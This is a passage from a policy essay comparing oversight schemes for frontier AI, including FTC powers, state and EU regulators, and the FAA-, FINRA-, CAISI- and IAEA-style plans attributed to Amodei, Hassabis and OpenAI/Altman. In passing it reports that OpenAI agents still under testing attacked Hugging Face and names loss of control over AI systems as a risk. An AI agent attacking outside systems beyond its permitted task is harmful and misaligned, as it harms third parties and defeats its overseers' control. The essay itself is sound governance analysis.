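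The executives' warnings are good evidence that the danger is foreseeable, but they don't prove that any company has broken a rule. Without a threshold set by the legislature, a judge would also have to decide how capable a model may be and when work could resume. Most judges would probably be reluctant to do that. An order would leave Moonshot and other developers outside the case free to continue.

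The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency doesn't have to prove wrongdoing to demand records. To win a deception case, it would have to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. To win an unfairness case, it would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

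Both tests fit a chatbot that misuses private data better than a research model that attacks another company. Hugging Face's users might count as injured consumers, but they had no dealings with OpenAI's prototype. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It can obtain an order setting out what the company must do, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so an ordinary consumer protection case could put a lab under long-term oversight.

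### Four public authorities compared

| | California | New York's AI office | EU AI Office | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Voters elect the attorney general; the governor appoints the emergency office's head | The legislature created it; it answers to a regulator the governor appoints | The Commission, under an EU law | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| What can it see? | Incident reports and risk summaries; more by subpoena | Incident reports, risk summaries and whatever its rules add | Documents and, if needed, the model itself | Documents and sworn testimony |
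| When? | Quarterly for internal use, and after incidents | The same, from 2027 | From notification onwards | Usually after a problem becomes known |
| What can it publish? | Anonymised annual reports; its lawsuits are public | An annual report from 2028 and a list of registered developers | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Complaints and orders |
| What can it stop? | Nothing under SB 53; it can ask a court | Nothing on safety grounds | Sales in the EU | Practices covered by an order |

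Public officials run all four authorities, with legal powers that no company board or invited evaluator can match. But METR's staff at Anthropic probably see more of a lab's day-to-day work than any of these authorities do.

### Are statutes worth the wait?

A statute binds companies that would never accept oversight voluntarily, and it still applies when a new chief executive or a nervous investor wants to cut safety spending. Even a law that only requires honesty can help, because a company that publishes a false safety claim now risks a penalty as well as criticism. With a statute, everyone also knows the rules in advance, whereas in June Anthropic lost its best models over a standard the government had never published.

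But legislation is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years after proposing it. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, still has not taken effect. Most of the open-weight models that testers now compare with frontier models did not exist when legislators drafted these rules.

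A threshold can also go out of date while the rest of a law remains sensible. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a company with revenue below $500 million could do so. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's approach is better here because the Commission can adjust the threshold itself, subject to objections from the Parliament and member governments.

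Officials also need to understand what they receive. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, but he cannot evaluate every new frontier model alone. New York plans to charge developers for its office's costs, which gives the office a steadier source of money, but it still has to persuade specialists to work for a state regulator.

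American states also face a hostile federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. The president cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them and courts could strike them down.

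The objection to 50 different sets of rules is reasonable, and New York's amendments met part of it by copying California. Both states let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Congress has not passed one, so for now a developer that wants a single national standard is asking the states to give up their rules before there is anything to replace them.

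## Plans for a permanent overseer: aviation, finance and nuclear regulators as models

In June and July 2026, while Washington was improvising restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the heads of the three leading labs each published a plan for a permanent overseer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic modeled his on aviation regulators, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on financial regulators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on nuclear regulators. All three want outsiders to examine frontier models, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release.

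### Amodei's plan and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which aircraft may carry passengers in the United States. A manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that a new design meets the agency's safety rules. This process usually takes five to nine years. The FAA also approves the factory and certifies each aircraft. If a fault appears later, the agency can order repairs or ground every plane of that type.

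In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei proposes something similar for AI. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 without any such tests or rules.

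Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that the rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research spending. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic asks for a power to "block or deter" dangerous releases but suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. A fine that deters a release is weaker than the FAA's power to refuse one, so the plan could end up less like aviation regulation than Amodei's comparison implies.

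Aviation and frontier AI both have a few large companies whose mistakes can kill people who never agreed to the risk. But an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so nine years of checking is a tolerable delay, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. Engineers also understand the causes of aircraft crashes much better than anyone understands why a model misbehaves.

Copying the FAA closely would go further than Amodei's plan in one way. An aircraft manufacturer needs the agency's permission before a prototype's first test flight, when only the crew is on board, while the blocking power in Amodei's plan applies to release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, a stage comparable to a test flight.

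The FAA's record also shows how a regulator with a strong veto can fail. The agency can't employ enough specialists, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. In 2017 it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, whose new software could push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had not fully explained the software to the agency. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the rest only after China and the European Union had done so.

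### Hassabis's plan and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that polices about 3,200 American brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. FINRA writes rules, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve the rules and hears appeals, which can then go to a federal court.

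*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls this arrangement a supervised self-regulatory organisation and notes that Congress has also used it for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas proposed one for AI in April, and Google adopted the idea in a policy paper in June.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open.

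At first, labs would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Companies would probably be legally safer slowing down under such a body than under a private agreement, although Thomas thinks Congress would still need to write an antitrust exception.

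Hassabis doesn't say when testing would change from voluntary to mandatory, or who would decide whether the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Finance is not an encouraging precedent. FINRA's predecessor opened in 1939, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983, though most had good commercial reasons to join before then.

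FINRA also does a different job from the one Hassabis has in mind. It mainly checks how brokers treat their customers, and it does not test each stock or bond for safety before anyone can buy it. If a broker cheats a customer, FINRA can order the broker to repay the money, but nobody could meaningfully compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. FINRA is a better model for how to fund and supervise an expert body than for what its experts should do.

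### Altman's forum and the IAEA

Altman told an AI summit in February that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that executives talked with heads of government about his idea for an international forum at the G7 summit in France on 17 June.

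Two weeks later Altman set out the idea in the *Financial Times*. He proposed a US-led forum that would agree safety standards, analyse what models can do and how dangerous they are, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying the forum would also "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". He cited international aviation rules and financial standards as models too.

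The IAEA, which began with almost nothing to inspect, now has about 180 member countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If material could be used in a bomb with little further work, they aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth within about a month. If a country cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't force it to stop. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

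The IAEA shows that rivals can accept shared inspections while they compete, which is Altman's main point. It is less helpful as a model for how an AI forum would carry out its checks. SiliconANGLE points out that developers train frontier models inside data centers that outsiders can barely see into. An inspector could count the chips there but would learn little about what they were computing. Inspectors also couldn't detect a copied model by looking for missing stock, as they can with stolen plutonium, because the lab would still have the original.

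Another difference is that the treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI forum on the same terms would exempt the two countries where developers build nearly all the most capable models.

Altman's forum might not include both of them. OpenAI's policy chief described it after the G7 lunch as a place for democratic countries to work together, whereas the Soviet Union was a member of the IAEA from the start. The reward for joining is also weaker than it looks, because a government that wants a capable model can download one of Moonshot's without promising anything.

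### OpenAI's evaluator that cannot say no

OpenAI had a more detailed plan for the United States itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed requiring CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and have to publish the findings and its response to them.

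If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would also hire an independent auditor each year. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine how the labs used powerful models internally and how close AI was to improving itself. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI writes that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. That is hard to reconcile with its plan, which leaves every release decision to the company developing the model. In the plan's defence, a new agency will make mistakes, and they will do less damage if it cannot veto releases. Its published findings could also deter a reckless release, and the plan would bar federal agencies from using models that had not been through a recognised evaluation.

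The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has two objections to the plan. First, the evaluation's effect would depend on CAISI's staffing, because an agency that always ran late would never delay anyone. Second, Congress could override state laws in a day, while usable tests and trained assessors might take years, leaving a period without working state or federal rules. The staffing concern is practical, since Kahn reported in July that CAISI's director had resigned after about three months.

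### One model under four plans

Suppose a lab in San Francisco finishes training a model on 1 March, starts using it internally the same day and plans to release it on 1 June. In May, outside testers discover that the model can substantially help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that users can get around its safeguards.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | OpenAI's federal plan | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
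| March and April, internal use | No one outside can stop it | No one outside can stop it | Assessors may look at it, but can't stop it | Not specified |
| Early May, notice | The lab must submit it for testing | The lab chooses to share it; later it must | The lab must submit it to CAISI | Depends on the standards members agree |
| Late May, testers find the flaw | The government can block release | At first the lab decides; later the model fails and can't go on sale in the US | CAISI recommends repairs and the lab decides | Experts can warn members |
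| 1 June, planned release | Only if the government allows it | Possible in the voluntary stage | Possible, with the findings made public | Possible unless national law forbids it |
| After release | The government can reverse it | The lab works with the body on a repair | The lab reports serious incidents | The forum can deny its benefits to rule-breakers |

Only Amodei's plan would give the government the power from the start to stop this release. Hassabis's plan would give it that power eventually. Under OpenAI's plan, the lab could ignore the warning and then face any response from the public, its customers and the courts.

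None of the four would let outsiders stop the lab from using the model in March. Thomas's version of the finance model would cover this gap, because developers' AI models would have to pass safety tests before being deployed, even internally.

If a developer in Beijing publishes a model's weights, the American plans could keep law-abiding companies from selling the model in the United States. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency keep a register of open-weight models that have passed its tests, and that American companies hosting a model be responsible for complying, but concedes that a determined user would still get a copy.

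### Could the labs capture their regulator?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former government officials and policy specialists, examined the FINRA idea for the Council on Foreign Relations. They think it could work, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* lists five unresolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. A government agency would face most of these too.

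A permanent overseer might lose its independence through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A regulator that depends on companies for money, staff and information can gradually start to see problems as they do.

FINRA's critics think this has happened to it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of a few million dollars than to obey the rules, according to Kahn. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label, though SLCG earns money advising on securities lawsuits.

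An AI version of FINRA would be easier to capture. FINRA can risk angering one of its 3,200 members, but if five labs shared an AI regulator's costs equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. The Washington Examiner article, which supports a limited version of the plan, therefore says that member companies should not decide which developers the rules cover.

Thomas has given the most thought to preventing capture:

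- Independent board members would outnumber the industry's by two or three. FINRA's board now has 12 public members and 10 from industry.
- The labs would elect the industry members together, so no company would own a seat.
- New independent members would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independents.
- A levy on companies that supply computing power would pay for everything.
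- If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could write one itself.

Thomas also reasonably expects the labs to want their competitors examined, though they would have less reason to want this if a lenient rule suited them all. The levy would make it harder for any one lab to threaten the budget. But Google and Microsoft both supply computing power and build models, so much of the money would come from companies with a direct interest in the rules.

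Nguyen and colleagues would set stricter limits on industry funding. The industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the people who define what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of working for the public interest would do the evaluations. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) would accept a self-regulatory body only as one part of AI regulation.

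A government regulator could still become dangerously dependent on the companies it oversees. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees and on Boeing's account of its own software, and this dependence on the company's expertise did more harm than any dependence on its money.

### The burden on smaller developers

Rules can also help large companies by keeping competitors out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process. A start-up would have to hire people for this work.

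All the plans try to spare small developers by limiting the heaviest duties to the most capable models. Thomas argues that taking part would cost a trivial amount compared with training a frontier model. That is probably right, but delays could matter more than money, because a month's delay hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Google.

The plans use different tests to decide which companies to oversee. Anthropic's thresholds, like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, would miss a company with too little revenue and research spending. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that company because they measure what its model can do. But the standards body would have to keep revising them, and a lab with influence over the body could push for benchmarks that covered its competitors' models but not its own.

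Open-weight developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more important for their models, and a rule that assumes later repairs is of little use. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear abilities that no government could control (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Google sells access to closed models, so open-source developers may want more than a seat on the board before they trust the tests.

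### Access, secrecy and unfinished tests

An independent board, like today's invited evaluators, could end up seeing only what the labs allow. Nguyen and colleagues propose that each lab make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

The body would also need people who can test frontier models well, most of whom work for the labs. Thomas puts their pay at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The pay limit is one of the better arguments for a private body. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a way to get hired by a lab.

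A body with early access to every lab's best model would attract spies. Its findings could also be dangerous, since a report that a model can design a weapon may help someone use the model to design one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which findings the public sees, which go only to the lab and which the government classifies. They expect officials to classify more and more if nobody sets limits first.

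Designing the tests may be the hardest part. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and existing benchmarks quickly become too easy for good models. Amodei describes the same trouble with Anthropic's own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements can end up putting 95% of the effort into things that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A law would be much harder to change than a company policy, which can be rewritten in a week.

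Suppose labs submit 20 models a year and one is dangerous. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, it will block an average of 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year. About 70% of the blocked models would be safe. These figures are invented, but dangerous models are presumably rarer than safe ones, so even a fairly accurate test would raise many false alarms. That might be acceptable if a block lasted two weeks while better testers rechecked the model. If it lasted a year, the labs would fight every decision and the regulator would probably become afraid to make any.

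Hassabis would update the tests about every three months and eventually have the body write secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass. Nguyen and colleagues would base certification more on a developer's monitoring and working methods than on any single version of a model, and would describe early results as provisional. Both ideas are sensible, but they make a mandatory pass-or-fail decision harder to defend, at least at first.

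### Who controls the power to block?

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against a company that has annoyed the president. The restrictions on Fable 5 came while Anthropic was fighting the administration in court. Amodei would limit the power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he does not specify those protections in the essay.

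Presidents used to have limited power to dismiss the heads of many American regulators. Thomas writes that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. That makes a private board more attractive, because only the board itself could dismiss its members.

This insulation is also the basis of the main constitutional objection. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law through people who were not appointed as the Constitution requires. On this view, Congress could not fix an AI version by choosing better board members, because private people would still hold the power. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, also opposes borrowing the model.

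The courts have not gone as far as Morgan. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules. In April 2026 a district court rejected a broader challenge. The Washington Examiner article concludes that a private body could test models and recommend action, but a government agency should make the final decision. It also proposes that any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

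That arrangement seems more likely to survive in court, but it loses some of the independence that made the private board appealing. A president who controls the agency could refuse to act on the experts' advice, but would find it harder to block a model the experts had passed, particularly if the law required the agency to publish its reasons and let the developer appeal.

### The White House plan stalls

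For a few weeks, the FINRA idea looked likely to be adopted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped write a proposal for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it by mid-July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Trump had not yet seen it. Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version, and even David Sacks, a frequent opponent of AI regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

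Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the White House announced the voluntary accord. At the event, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

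It is unclear whether the accord replaced the draft order. The two differ a good deal, because each company that signed the accord hires its own auditor, while a FINRA-style body would apply the same tests to all of them. Hassabis had hoped the new body would be working before the end of the year. Thomas thinks a president could start a voluntary version by executive order, using the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, but that only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

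### The five questions, put to the plans

| | Amodei's FAA model | Hassabis's FINRA model | OpenAI's federal plan | Altman's IAEA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | The government, directly or by authorising private testers | A mostly independent board under a federal supervisor; who picks the first members is open | Congress and the Commerce Department | Governments that join, led by the US |
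| What can it see? | Models above the threshold, and security details on request | Models that labs share; later, every frontier model for the US market | Models due for release, and periodic assessments of internal use | Not specified |
| When? | Before release, and afterwards | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, up to a legal deadline | Not specified |
| What can it publish? | Independent evaluators publish their reviews | Not specified | Developers must disclose its findings | Analyses of capabilities and risks |
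| What can it stop? | A release that poses one of four risks | Nothing at first; later, US releases | Nothing | Access to shared technology for those who break the rules |

### Who speaks for other countries?

Three of these plans would have Washington make decisions that affect everyone, and the fourth would put it in charge of an international forum. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funds for the study of harms such as the loss of privacy.

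Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and the benefits of AI, and keep chips from non-members. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. This might give allied governments real influence. A poor country with no chips to share would gain little and could only accept the terms. China would have a further reason to build its own chip supply.

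Others want governments to have more say than Altman's forum seems to offer. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are binding. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and several co-writers think a US-led forum would be better than every country improvising alone, but they want a global agency because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states (*We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*).

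On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France promoted. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing warnings could still be useful, since the summer's break-ins involved more than one company. But "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to allow testing.

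The United Nations has the best claim to speak for everyone. All 193 member states could join companies and researchers at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

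A year is very fast for the United Nations, but at the pace METR measured, the best AI models would by then complete tasks about ten times as long as they can now. The secretary-general also can't compel anyone. A framework without the United States and China would leave out the governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers, and either country can veto action in the Security Council.

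Governments outside those two already have some influence through their markets, as the European Union does under its AI Act. Aviation provides a reason to value that influence. After the 737 MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the plane themselves before letting it fly again, because they no longer wanted to rely on the FAA's judgement. Thomas favours a long-term system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. That would save developers from repeating the same tests, but it would remove the second review that Europe wanted in 2019.

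In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies build AGI under rules set by their home government, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. Foreign shareholders would profit if the project succeeded, so their countries would have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. Bostrom argues that this model would be easier to start than a secret national project or an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, because companies, shares and property law already exist.

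Anthropic's share sale suggests that selling shares can spread influence only so far. The company sold only about 5% of itself, so even if foreign governments had bought all of those shares, they would have held a small minority stake, and Anthropic's Trust would still have elected some of the directors. Most of the world's people also lack the savings to buy shares, so they are left out unless governments or charities buy on their behalf.

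Ownership may be a better way to share the profits from AGI than to control its risks. Shareholders want the company to do well, and those who feared a particular model would need a majority or a sympathetic board to stop it. Foreign shareholders would also remain subject to the company's home government. An order like the one in June could cut off a country's hospitals from a model even if that country's pension funds owned a tenth of the company that made it.
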